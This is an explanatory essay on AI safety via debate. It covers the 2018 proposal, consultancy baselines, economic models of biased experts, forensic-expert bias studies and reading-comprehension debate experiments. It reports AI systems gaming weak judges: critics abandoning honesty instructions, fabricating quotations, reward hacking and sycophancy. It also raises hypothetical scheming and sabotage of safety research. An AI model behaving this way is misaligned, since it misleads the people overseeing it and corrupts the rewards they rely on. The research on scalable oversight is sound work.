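# Persuasive falsehoods in expert debate: interest, sycophancy, deception and the incentive to be honest

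## What is expert debate, and when is a judge misled?

Expert debate is a way to answer a question that the person responsible for the answer cannot settle alone. Two experts, who may be people or AI systems, argue for opposing answers, or one attacks the other's answer. A judge who knows less than either expert reads the exchange and decides which answer is correct. Criminal trials rest on a similar idea. Since 2018, AI researchers have studied debate as a way to train and supervise AI systems whose work people cannot check by themselves.

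Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, describe an AI company that gives research tasks to an AI agent. Each task would take a person five to fifteen days, and the agent returns something like a research paper. Staff could check the paper by redoing the work, but that would defeat the purpose of having the agent. If they instead reward the agent for papers that look right, they may get papers that look right but are wrong.

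### The 2018 proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, describe the game on which later work builds. Two AI agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner, having been told, for example, to favour the agent who said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one agent gains the other loses. In training, a system plays the game many times against copies of itself, and reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour wins. After training, the developer can ask the system for an answer without running the debate.

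"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped after the opening answers would not have heard about the passport problem. The exchange leaves out nearly everything else one could say about Alaska and Bali, because it follows a single line of objection and reply until it reaches a point the judge can assess. A debate can therefore be short even when the full case for an answer is enormous.

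All of this depends on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If it holds, a false statement hurts the chances of the agent who makes it, because the opponent will expose it. Irving and colleagues hoped that both agents would then tell the truth as convincingly as they can in the game's Nash equilibria, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Later theorists have proved guarantees of this sort for particular sets of rules. Whether the assumption holds for real judges and topics is an empirical question, as Irving and colleagues said.

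In their own first test, which was small, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. With random pixels, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When two debaters, one committed to the true digit and one to a false one, took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, the true digit won 88.9% of the time. The debaters could select pixels that suited their case but could not fake any, so the experiment tested the effect of slanted evidence but not of invented evidence.

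Irving and colleagues acknowledged in their 2018 paper that judges may believe what they want to hear, and that training a very capable system to be as convincing as possible sounds much like training it to deceive. They rejected the idea of rewarding both agents whenever both are honest, because nobody has a definition of honesty to build into the reward, and two agents with a shared reward could settle on the same lie. Debate therefore relies on each agent's opponent to expose its dishonesty.

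### Interest, sycophancy and deliberate deception

A judge can reach a false verdict because an expert gains from it, because of what the judge already believes, or because an expert wants the verdict to be false. These causes need different remedies, but discussions of "dishonest" AI often treat them as one problem.

An *interested expert*, such as a barrister, is one whose reward depends on the verdict and not on whether it is true. Any AI system trained to win debates is an interested expert, and the training can override instructions to be impartial. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google DeepMind model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions, with a weaker model as judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes went to the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the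 critic 0.25. One version of the critic's instructions told it to act as an honest broker, confirming correct solutions and attacking only material flaws. With these instructions, the critic often conceded early in training. Late in training it rarely did, and it behaved just like a critic told to make the strongest case against the solver.

*Sycophancy* means agreeing with or flattering a listener at the expense of accuracy. A sycophantic expert has no stake in any particular answer, and would defend the opposite one to a judge with opposite views. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) describes the extreme case, in which the judge forms a view before hearing anything and the expert is rewarded for agreeing with it. The expert then earns the most reward by arguing for whatever the judge already believes.

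Ordinary AI training can drift towards that case. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs and the ratings become its reward. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if the raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, this method trains models to sound truthful whether or not they are. Replacing the human rater with an AI model does not remove the problem. In the 2026 paper, Kenton and colleagues list sycophancy, bragging and misleading the user as behaviours that both human and AI raters tend to reward by mistake. Earning high reward by exploiting errors in how reward is given is called *reward hacking*, or *judge hacking* when the errors are the judge's.

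A *deliberately deceptive expert* tries to make the judge reach a false verdict. Another part of the 2026 experiments shows how this differs from mere interest. The ordinary critic earned reward for each vote against the solution, whether or not the solution was correct. In a separate run, the researchers told the critic to make the judge reach the wrong conclusion, which meant attacking correct solutions and defending incorrect ones. A deceptive expert with the true answer to defend therefore has a reason to defend it badly, while an interested expert will tell the truth whenever that helps it win.

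The problem can arise without such a prompt. Buhl and colleagues worry that training could give a system goals its developers never intended, and that a research agent with such goals might sabotage safety work by reporting false results. They note that experts disagree about how likely this is. Such behavior may develop from milder faults. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) cite experiments in which language models went from simple exploits such as sycophancy to tampering with their own reward. They also raise the hypothesis, which remains a conjecture, that more powerful systems might go further and engage in *scheming*, which means performing well in training in order to gain power later.

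These experts can look identical to the judge. Bowman (2023), in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, took this as a reason to use an adversarial procedure. We can often assume that a person who offers to argue for a claim believes it. Bowman did not want to assume this about language models, and compared the situation to a criminal trial, where everyone's motives are somewhat suspect.

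Whether an opponent helps depends on why an expert misleads the judge. Experts with opposing interests have strong reason to expose each other, but experts who flatter the same judge may both appeal to the same prejudice. An opponent doesn't protect the judge when a deceptive expert is defending the true answer and loses on purpose.

### Hearing one expert, or none

The simplest way to test whether debate helps is to compare it with *direct answering*, in which the judge answers alone. This baseline is often too easy to beat. In many experiments the debaters can read a document that the judge cannot, so a judge working alone has less information as well as less help.

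Michael and colleagues therefore introduced *consultancy*, in which the judge questions one expert, the consultant, who argues for an answer without an opponent. A coin flip decides which answer, so the consultant defends the false one half the time. The design deliberately builds in dishonesty to imitate a worst case of training on human approval. In their study, human judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% of the time after consultancies.

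Consultancy is also a fair description of how most people now use AI. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the judge's position. The coin flip is unrealistic, however, because chatbots are not told to defend the wrong answer half the time.

An expert's role can be *assigned*, meaning the experimenter chooses which answer the expert defends, or *open*, meaning the expert chooses. Kenton and colleagues tested both in 2024. In their open consultancy, the consultant defends the answer it prefers. In their open debate, one debater does the same and the other must take the opposite side. The 2018 proposal also allowed both agents to defend the same answer.

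The 2024 team ran no new conversations for the open conditions, in which the expert "chooses" its answer. They kept the transcripts in which the assigned answer matched the one the model gave when asked directly, so "chooses" here means arguing for the answer the model thinks is true. *Open consultancy* (Roger, 2024) had proposed a more demanding version, in which the expert is trained to be as convincing as possible and picks whichever side it can argue best. Roger reasoned that if true answers are easier to argue for, even a scheming expert will end up choosing them, because training punishes any other choice. One reply to his post denied that true answers are easier to argue for. A judge with no expertise might accept a plausible argument that the square root of three is rational and, on another day, a plausible argument that it is irrational. On this view, comparing two arguments reveals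 the truth, and a lone expert never gives the judge that comparison. The two sides disagree about a factual question, how persuasive truth is when nobody contests it.

### Two kinds of error

A judge can accept a false answer or reject a true one. Accuracy scores count these errors equally, but the two affect a system in training differently. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) explains that accepting a false answer rewards the reasoning behind it and so teaches the system that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a true answer only withholds a reward the system had earned. The first error also compounds, because whatever made the bad argument persuasive becomes more common in the next round of training.

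Consultancy is very vulnerable to this. In the 2024 experiments with open roles, judges found a consultant about equally convincing whether it chose the right answer or the wrong one. Training a consultant on such verdicts would reinforce the mistakes it already makes.

The asymmetry that Elasky and colleagues describe holds for the expert who proposes the answer, but not for a critic in training. Under the constant-sum reward of the 2026 mathematics experiments, the critic earns reward for a bogus objection if the judge rejects a sound solution. In those experiments, the critic learned to fabricate quotations from the solution when the judge was weakened. When two debaters defend the only two possible answers, the judge makes both errors at once, because rejecting the true answer means accepting the false one.

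A judge may also decline to decide. In Bowman's version of debate, a judge who has not seen a fully satisfactory case can stay at 50–50 even if one debater performed much better. This produces fewer answers but makes them more reliable. Irving and colleagues similarly held that honest ignorance is fine, while successful lies could be disastrous.

### Why the baseline matters

Suppose a judge believes whatever a lone expert, or consultant, says about 100 questions with two possible answers each. If a coin flip assigns the consultant's side, the consultant defends about 50 true answers and the judge scores about 50%. If the consultant chooses its own side and is right 90% of the time, the same judge scores 90%. If the judge scores 80% with debate on the same questions, debate is 30 points better than the assigned consultant but 10 points worse than the open one.

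A little algebra shows what each comparison measures. Let *q* be the share of questions on which the expert defends the true answer, *t* the chance that the judge believes the expert when the expert is right, and *f* the chance when the expert is wrong. Then

accuracy = *q* × *t* + (1 − *q*) × (1 − *f*).

When *q* is one half, this reduces to ½ + (*t* − *f*)/2. Accuracy then depends only on the gap between *t* and *f*, so blind trust and blind suspicion are both no better than chance. When *q* is 0.9, blind trust is right 90% of the time.

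One of the researchers behind the consultancy experiments gave roughly this defence in a reply to Roger. Nobody proposed to answer real questions by consulting an expert who lies half the time. The coin flip gives every method the same starting point, so the judge's score reflects what the method added. The defence is sound, but a very trusting judge is still a weak baseline. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael said that the AI judge in one influential set of experiments had believed the lone consultant about 90% of the time. If the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, such a judge cannot score above 60%, even if it is right every time it disbelieves the consultant.

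Open roles bring the opposite problem, because a judge can score well just by agreeing with the model. The model in the 2024 experiments preferred the correct answer on 88%, 84% and 71% of questions, depending on the type of task. A July 2024 correction to the team's online post, also titled *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, raised the reported accuracy of open consultancy. The original analysis had mistakenly used the weaker judge model's preferred answer instead of the consultant's. After the correction, weak judges in open consultancy did about as well as the consultant did alone, and better than they did in open debate. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) argue in *Confirmation bias* that any method of supervision should have to do better than simple deference to a model that is usually right.

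The test is hard, but a high score doesn't necessarily show that a method supervises the AI. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues describe OpenTrust, a procedure in which the AI picks an answer and the judge always believes it. With a mostly truthful AI and a weak judge, OpenTrust would outscore every serious method. Yet it would provide no supervision, because the judge would still believe the AI if it started to lie.

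Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose measuring the expert's incentive to be honest. They take the logarithm of the probability the judge gives the true answer after an expert argues for it, and subtract the logarithm of the probability the judge gives the false answer after an expert argues for that. If the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference is about 0.29 in favour of telling the truth. Under OpenTrust, both probabilities are 1, so the expert has no incentive to be honest. Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the measure. To obtain the second probability, they had to instruct ordinary language models to argue for false answers, and a model that lies on request may be a poor stand-in for one that has learned to lie because lying is rewarded.

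## How does an expert's stake in the verdict change what the judge learns?

Economists have modelled advice from interested experts since the early 1980s. As *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains, most of their models belong to one of two families. In *cheap-talk* models, the expert can say anything without penalty, and the judge cannot check any of it. In *disclosure* models, the expert can withhold evidence but cannot falsify it. Debates between AI systems fall between the two, because a judge can usually check some but not all of what a debater says.

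### One expert and no way to check

Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied a well-informed sender whose message leads a receiver to take an action that affects them both. They showed that, in equilibrium, a biased sender divides the range of possible truths into intervals and in effect reports only which interval the truth lies in.

Suppose a judge must set a damages award, and the right award, *x*, is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The judge wants to award *x*, while the expert wants an award of *x* + 1/20. Each one's loss is the square of the difference between the actual award and the one they wanted. Both know all of this, but only the expert knows *x*.

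The judge cannot rely on exact reports here. If the judge believed them, an expert who saw 0.40 would report 0.45. If the judge instead subtracted 0.05 from every report, the expert would report 0.50. The expert can offset any fixed discount because it knows the amount.

Vague reports can work. Let the expert say only "low", "middle" or "high", and let the judge respond with the midpoint of the matching interval. An expert whose *x* sits exactly on a boundary must then be indifferent between the two neighbouring words, since otherwise experts near the boundary would misuse them. With a bias of *b*, this condition makes each interval longer than the one below it by 4*b*, which is 1/5 here. If the lowest interval has length *L*, then

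*L* + (*L* + 1/5) + (*L* + 2/5) = 1,

so *L* = 2/15. The cut-offs are at 2/15 and 7/15, and the judge awards 1/15, 3/10 or 11/15. At the lower cut-off the expert wants 2/15 + 1/20 = 11/60, which is exactly halfway between the two lower awards. A fourth word would not fit, because the extra lengths alone would add up to 6/5.

"Low" therefore tells the judge that the truth lies in a narrow band, while "high" leaves more than half the range possible. An expert who wants a large award gives the judge the most information by recommending a small one.

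The judge's average squared error is about 0.016, compared with 0.083 without an expert and zero with an honest one. The judge makes no mistakes, and the whole loss comes from the expert's bias. The expert's own average loss is about 0.018, but would be only 0.0025 if it could commit to telling the exact truth, which it has no way to do. Once the expert's bias reaches 1/4, the judge cannot learn anything from the expert.

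An expert who wants to win a yes-or-no verdict tells the judge even less, because such an expert wants the same verdict whatever the truth is. *Welfare and competition in expert advice markets* (Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari, 2024) proves that these experts convey no information when lying carries no penalty. Yet in the consultancy experiments of Michael and colleagues, human judges who questioned a lone consultant did far better than chance. They must have relied on something that cheap-talk models leave out, such as arguments they could partly check.

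### Evidence an expert can hide but not forge

Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) is one of the papers that began the family of disclosure models. Its best-known result is that a listener can infer bad news from silence.

Imagine an engineer who works for a contractor and has tested the contractor's bridge. The test gives a score from 1 to 5, with each score equally likely. The engineer wants the judge to think the score is high, and can show the judge the test certificate or say nothing, but cannot alter the certificate.

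If every engineer kept quiet, the judge would guess the average score, which is 3. An engineer with a 4 or a 5 therefore does better by showing the certificate. The judge can work this out, and so takes silence to mean a 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2. An engineer with a 3 now does better by showing the certificate too. Silence then means a 1 or a 2, so an engineer with a 2 also shows it. Only an engineer with a 1 has no reason to, so the judge correctly reads silence as a 1 and learns the score in every case, even though the only expert is biased and has no opponent.

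Economists call this reasoning *unravelling*. For it to work, the judge must know which way the engineer leans, follow every step of it, and be sure that a certificate exists. If some engineers never ran the test, one with a bad score can stay silent and pass for one of them. In the experiments that Albertazzi and colleagues review, unravelling was incomplete. People tend to guess too high when a sender says nothing, so a sender with a poor result gains by staying silent.

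Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that a sophisticated and well-informed judge may not need competition between experts to reach the right decision. Competition is not generally enough for a judge who lacks those qualities, but even an unsophisticated judge can decide correctly if the experts' interests are sufficiently opposed.

To see why, suppose the town has its own engineer, who has the same test results as the contractor's. The judge is naive, believing any certificate and inferring nothing from what an engineer leaves out. The contractor's engineer shows three good results and omits seven bad ones, so the judge leans towards the contractor. The town's engineer then shows the other seven. Whenever the judge leans towards a verdict that the full evidence doesn't support, the side that should win has a motive to correct the judge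 and the evidence to do it, so the judge doesn't need to reason about anyone's motives.

This argument depends almost entirely on the assumption that nobody can get away with a false statement. If the contractor's engineer could forge certificates that the town's engineer could not discredit, the judge would have conflicting documents and the dispute would be cheap talk again. The case for AI debate depends in the same way on Irving and colleagues' assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The losing side must also hold the missing evidence, and the judge must be able to understand it.

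Showing evidence must also be easy. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, found that a judge can be worse off with more experts when disclosure is burdensome. An expert expects the other side's evidence to move the judge, on average, towards what the expert already knows, so it gains less from either disclosing or hiding evidence. If disclosure is burdensome, the expert therefore discloses less when there are other experts. If hiding or falsifying evidence is burdensome, it hides less, and the judge benefits.

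Without proper safeguards, attacking an opponent's silence can also make a court's decisions worse. Fluet and Lanzi found this in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, which models a cross-examiner who tries to persuade the court that the other party withheld something relevant.

### When a second expert helps

In *A model of expertise* (2001), Krishna and Morgan returned to claims that cannot be checked. A decision maker consults two biased experts, one after the other. Consulting both is never better than consulting one if they lean the same way, but always better if they lean in opposite directions. In the damages example, a second expert who also wants too large an award does not want to correct the first one's exaggeration, but one who wants too small an award does. A single round still cannot reveal the whole truth, but a longer debate with rebuttals may.

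This looks like a strong argument for debate even when the judge can check nothing, but it depends on experts whose preferred decision changes with the truth, as in the damages example. Albertazzi and colleagues' result about lying without penalty covers two opposed experts as well as one, so when debaters care only about winning, opposition alone does not make their uncheckable claims informative.

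In *A Delegation-Based Theory of Expertise*, a second expert can help even if it is at least as biased as the first, and the decision maker prefers two experts with equal biases to two with opposite ones. The subject matter also makes a difference. In *Experimental Implementations and Robustness of Fully Revealing Equilibria in Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, Lai, Lim and Wang (2011) gave receivers a two-part question. Each sender shared the receiver's interests on one part but not on the question as a whole. Receivers identified the truth significantly more often with two senders than with one. In *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees*, Battaglini, Lai and colleagues (2016) likewise found that advice from two biased committees improved a legislature's decisions. However, according to Albertazzi and colleagues, the later published version of that work found no gain from consulting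 a second expert.

### Paying partisans to search

The experts discussed so far knew the facts from the start. In practice, somebody has to find them, and the judge often cannot see how hard anyone looked. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) argued in *Advocates* that this is a reason to pay partisans.

Suppose a regulator can widen a drug's licence, withdraw it or leave it unchanged. It leaves the licence unchanged if there is strong evidence on both sides or no evidence at all. The regulator cannot observe how hard an investigator works and can tie pay only to the decision. If it pays a single neutral investigator for a change in the licence, an investigator who has found evidence for widening it will avoid looking for evidence against. If it pays for leaving the licence unchanged, the investigator can earn the money by doing nothing. Two advocates, each paid when the decision goes their way,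 both have a reason to search. They also have a reason to hide evidence against their own side, so the regulator depends on each to uncover what the other has hidden. AI debaters in training face similar incentives.

Legal scholars compare this *adversarial* procedure with an *inquisitorial* one, in which the judge investigates. In *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, Shin found the adversarial procedure strictly better in a model where the arbitrator was, on average, as well informed as the two parties. In *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, Kobayashi and Froeb (2000) concluded that neither procedure is better in every case. Their adversarial court hears only each party's most favourable piece of evidence and bases its estimate on the difference between the two, while their inquisitorial court averages a neutral sample.

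Two extremes can be more informative than a neutral average. If ten measurements are each equally likely to fall anywhere in a fixed range centered on the truth, the midpoint between the highest and the lowest is usually a better estimate than the average of all ten. But if a few measurements are wildly wrong, the average is much safer.

### Do experts lean towards whoever hires them?

In all these models, biased experts know the truth and calculate how much of it to share. Real expert witnesses may instead come to see the case as their client does. Court records cannot show whether this happens, because lawyers choose their experts. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*, prosecutors and defence lawyers look for psychologists who are likely to support their side. A prosecution expert who gives harsh assessments may therefore have been giving them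 before being hired.

In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues got around the problem by deceiving 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists. They paid the experts to review the same offenders' files, but led some to believe that they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. The experts then scored each offender on two standard risk instruments. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores, by up to 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap that large means that a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias.

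The bias depended on how much room the instrument left for judgement. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, note that it was clearer on a clinician-rated checklist of psychopathic traits than on the more standardised Static-99R, which estimates the risk of sexual reoffending. Murrie and Boccaccini later sent the experts their scores so that they could compare themselves with others, but according to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the experts still did not recognise their own bias.

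This is a difficulty for the economic models, because a penalty for lying gives an expert who sincerely believes a slanted score no reason to change it. An opponent has no lie to expose, but might still help by contesting the score.

Later attempts to produce the effect have had mixed results. Otzipka and Volbert gave 159 psychologists and psychology students an ambiguous summary of a child sexual abuse case and told each of them that the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court had engaged them. Participants rated the credibility of the allegation from 0 to 100 and listed the evidence they found most compelling. Among those using the ordinary method, average ratings were 27.6 for the victim's lawyer, 24.2 for the court and 21.5 for the defence. Across the whole sample, the differences between sides just missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.060). The evidence participants stressed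 differed significantly between those assigned to the defence and those assigned to the victim's lawyer, but only just (*p* = 0.047).

The two results fall just either side of the significance threshold, so they are weak evidence that the hiring side affects the choice of evidence but not the conclusion. They are also consistent with a small bias in both. Half the participants used a structured method for comparing rival hypotheses, which did not significantly reduce the bias. Otzipka and Volbert also describe two earlier studies that used the same letters from fictitious clients, and the effect appeared in only one of them. The 2013 experiment remains the best evidence because its participants were practising experts who thought the work was real.

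### Competing experts in the laboratory

Block, Parker and co-authors compared adversarial and inquisitorial procedures in experiments where the parties held different pieces of information. Auditors enforced a rule against perjury. According to Albertazzi and colleagues, a party who falsified or even embellished information forfeited its entire potential payoff. The parties could therefore hide facts but had little reason to invent them, much as in the disclosure models.

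*Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making* (Block and Parker, 2000) looked at cases in which the decisive facts never came out. Participants did not interpret that silence as Shin's theory predicts a rational arbitrator would. Those in the adversarial procedure were more inclined than those in the inquisitorial one to split the money equally. A party whose hidden facts would have cost it everything can therefore keep half by saying nothing, whereas unravelling depends on judges who penalise silence.

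Albertazzi and colleagues tested competition more directly, with 192 students in groups of three. In each of 30 rounds, the computer drew a number between −100 and 100, and a decision maker had to guess whether it was positive or negative. One sender always gained from a guess of "positive" and the other from a guess of "negative". Senders could misreport the number, but paid more for bigger lies. Decision makers were right 72.2% of the time when only one sender reported and 74.0% when both did. They did not earn significantly more with two senders, while total spending on lies roughly doubled.

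Decision makers were right 95% of the time when the two opponents' reports agreed and 49% of the time when they conflicted, so the reports helped only when they agreed. Debaters who are assigned opposing sides can't agree, so if debate helps a judge, the help must come from their arguments.

*Nothing But the Truth?* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2008) came closer to testing that. Its 324 participants answered two-option mathematics questions, winning or losing 50 cents on each. Before each question, the researchers showed two participants the correct answer and asked them to advise the rest. One adviser earned 50 cents for every correct answer in the group and lost the same amount for every wrong one. The other had the opposite incentive, and so was paid to deceive. Everyone knew there was one of each but not which was which, so in theory the group should have ignored them both.

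Boudreau and McCubbins are inconsistent about whether competition alone improved decisions. They report in their abstract that it did, but in their results section that it tended not to, compared with people answering alone. Both statements could be true if competition helped only when both advisers told the truth. Participants seem to have trusted advisers who agreed, which was sensible because both advisers seldom lied at once.

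Fines worked much better. A $15 fine for each lie raised the chance of a truthful statement by 44 percent. A $1 fine did about as well, even though a successful lie could earn $5.50. The researchers found no significant difference between the two fines, but they had only 492 statements spread over eleven conditions and could easily have missed a moderate difference. Checking statements did not make the advisers significantly more honest unless a fine came with it.

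In another version, the advisers could give reasons and answer each other up to three times. This did not make them more honest. The adviser with an interest in right answers always told the truth and the other always lied, so the group heard a contradiction every time. Their decisions were still significantly better than those of people answering alone. The questions were school-level mathematics, where a good reason can let listeners work out the answer themselves. In a follow-up, *Competition in the Courtroom*, Boudreau and McCubbins (2009) found that competing testimony alone did not bring less sophisticated participants up to the level of sophisticated ones.

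## Does an opponent protect a judge who cannot see the evidence?

To test debate, researchers need questions that the experts can answer but the judge cannot, and whose answers someone else can mark. One way is to show a text to the experts but not the judge. Most of the early experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice reading questions, and drew mainly on its science fiction stories. The stories are several thousand words long, and because they are fiction, a judge who hasn't read them can rarely guess the answers.

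The evidence on debate began with these experiments. Kenton and colleagues objected in 2024 that hiding a text limits the judge artificially. A very capable AI system will probably differ from its supervisors in how well it reasons, not only in what it has read. Kenton's team and later researchers removed the hidden text, although the debaters in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) still had a QuALITY story that the judge could not read.

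### Two early failures

In the first of these studies, the judge could see the story only briefly. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues paid 14 freelance writers to argue for a right or a wrong answer and support it with up to three extracts. The writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and a larger one if that answer was wrong, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

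The judges were 194 online workers with 90 seconds per question. On some questions they saw only the story, on others they also saw the extracts, and on the rest they saw the extracts and the arguments. In one group, which made up about half the questions, they were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone and 73.3% with the extracts. Adding the arguments did not improve on that, with 71.7% right. In a later survey, nearly a quarter of the workers who replied said they had ignored the arguments because they did not trust them.

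The writers had not answered each other's arguments, which might have explained the result. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues therefore added a round of counter-arguments and gave judges five minutes. Judges were right 74.8% of the time with only the story and extracts, and 72.2% of the time when they also read the arguments and counter-arguments, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the scoring gave judges little reason to abstain, those who read arguments were more often confidently wrong.

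### Hiding the whole story

Michael and colleagues got a better result in 2023 after changing several things at once. Their judges could not open the story at all, but they could question the debaters and continue the debate for as long as they thought it worthwhile.

The 19 participants served as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates from New York University's debate team, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student who had spent six years studying Jewish legal argument. The researchers chose questions that most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but every reader with unlimited time got right. One debater defended the right answer and the other the most tempting wrong one.

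The debaters wrote their opening statements without seeing each other's. After that, the judge and the two debaters wrote in turn until the judge stopped the debate. Each turn could run to 750 characters, including up to 250 quoted from the story. The software highlighted these quotations, so the judge knew that the words appeared there.

On every turn the judge also gave a probability for each answer. The last of these set the score:

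judge's score = log₂(*p*) − 0.05 × *t*

Here *p* is the probability the judge assigned to the right answer, and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who stopped at once would score 0 if certain and correct, −1 if undecided, and −6.6 after giving the right answer only a 1% chance, because the logarithm penalizes false confidence heavily. Judges also get the best average score by reporting their real belief. For example, a judge who is 70% sure scores −0.88 on average by saying so, and −1.10 by claiming to be 90% sure.

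The penalty for continuing existed because debaters who went on long enough would reveal the whole story, and the judge would no longer need them. Each debater's score was the logarithm of the probability the judge gave that debater's answer. Debaters received no penalty for length, since one who expected to lose might otherwise have argued badly to end the debate sooner. Scores determined leaderboard rankings and did not affect the judges' hourly pay.

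Consultancies followed the same rules, except that the lone consultant could write and quote twice as much per turn. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Debates were also 68% as long as consultancies, and took an average of 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0.

Dishonest consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time. If about half the consultants were dishonest, judges must have been right about 88% of the time with honest ones. A dishonest consultant could not guarantee an even chance of deceiving the judge by staying silent, because the judge knew which answer the consultant was supposed to defend and would have found the silence suspicious.

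Consultancy looks worse by score than by accuracy. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies, so the average consultancy judge would have scored higher by answering 50–50 at the start and stopping. The penalty for extra rounds accounts for at most 0.2 of that shortfall. The rest must come from judges who were too sure of wrong answers.

The evidence for the 10-point gap in accuracy is not strong. The gap, measured across 154 debates and 96 consultancies, is only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.04), and remained so after the researchers adjusted for differences between judges. They also began collecting debates in February 2023 but did not devise consultancy until June, so the mix of participants and their amount of practice differed between the two.

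### How the judges went wrong

Michael and colleagues reviewed the transcripts that ended in a wrong verdict. In 52% of the wrong consultancies, the judge failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, and in 46% of the wrong debates, the honest debater failed to use important evidence from the story. Each percentage represents only about a dozen transcripts, and a transcript could contain several errors.

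A judge in a consultancy has to ask for evidence without knowing what exists. In feedback sessions, participants worked out tactics for both roles. A judge could ask the consultant to extend a quotation or quote from parts of the story that had not come up. A dishonest consultant could reply that the story contained no evidence for the other answer, or could act as cooperative as possible to avoid suspicion. In a debate, the judge doesn't need to know where to look, because the opponent has read the story and wants to produce the missing passage.

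Judges also made mistakes. In a third of the debates they got wrong, they stopped after one round or immediately after changing their minds, so nobody could answer the point that had persuaded them. In 38%, they missed a clear argument from the honest debater.

Michael and colleagues expected greater skill to reduce the main error in debates, because better debaters would overlook less evidence, and to worsen the main error in consultancies, because better consultants would hide evidence more effectively. This is plausible, but a more skilled dishonest debater would also be better at explaining evidence away. The researchers accepted that only further experiments could show which effect was larger.

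### Does skill favour the truth?

They had some evidence from GPT-4, a language model that argued much less well than the students. Human judges were right 78% of the time after GPT-4 debates and 80% after its consultancies, so having an opponent made no detectable difference. With skilled people arguing instead of GPT-4, accuracy was higher in debate and lower in consultancy, as the researchers predicted, but neither difference was statistically significant.

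GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer and 74% of the time when it defended the right one, perhaps because a clumsy lie could show that the consultant was dishonest, but nothing could prove that it was honest. GPT-4 also debated poorly. In its debates, 35% of the quoted text repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% in the students' debates, and judges rated it much lower than the students at engaging with its opponent's arguments.

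Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, deliberately varied the debaters' skill. Language models debated for three rounds, with a limit of 900 words for the whole transcript, and both people and models judged. The table shows how often the judges chose the correct answer out of two.

| Judge | No expert | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
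| Language model (GPT-4-Turbo) | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Human judges did 10 points better with debate than with consultancy, the same gap as in 2023, while the model judge did 22 points better. The human judges' errors were also similar to those in 2023. Among the 161 wrong verdicts this time, the judge had failed to extract key evidence in 74% of the consultancies, and the honest debater had chosen poor quotations in 67% of the debates.

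Khan and colleagues made their debaters more persuasive without retraining them. In the main method, *best-of-N*, a debater wrote up to 32 versions of an argument and another model picked the one most likely to convince the judge. That model was given neither the story nor the right answer, so it could select only for persuasiveness. Best-of-N worked better than the other method, in which a model criticised the draft and the debater revised it.

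The researchers then ran a tournament between 20 debaters and rated them with Elo, the system used to rank chess players. A debater with a lead of 100 points should win about 64% of the time. Each debater had one rating for defending right answers and another for wrong ones. The rating for right answers was higher, and the gap was wider for debaters who were more persuasive overall. When a model debated a copy of itself, the judge was more accurate if the model was more persuasive. But selecting consultants for persuasiveness helped them more when they were defending the wrong answer, and the judge's accuracy fell.

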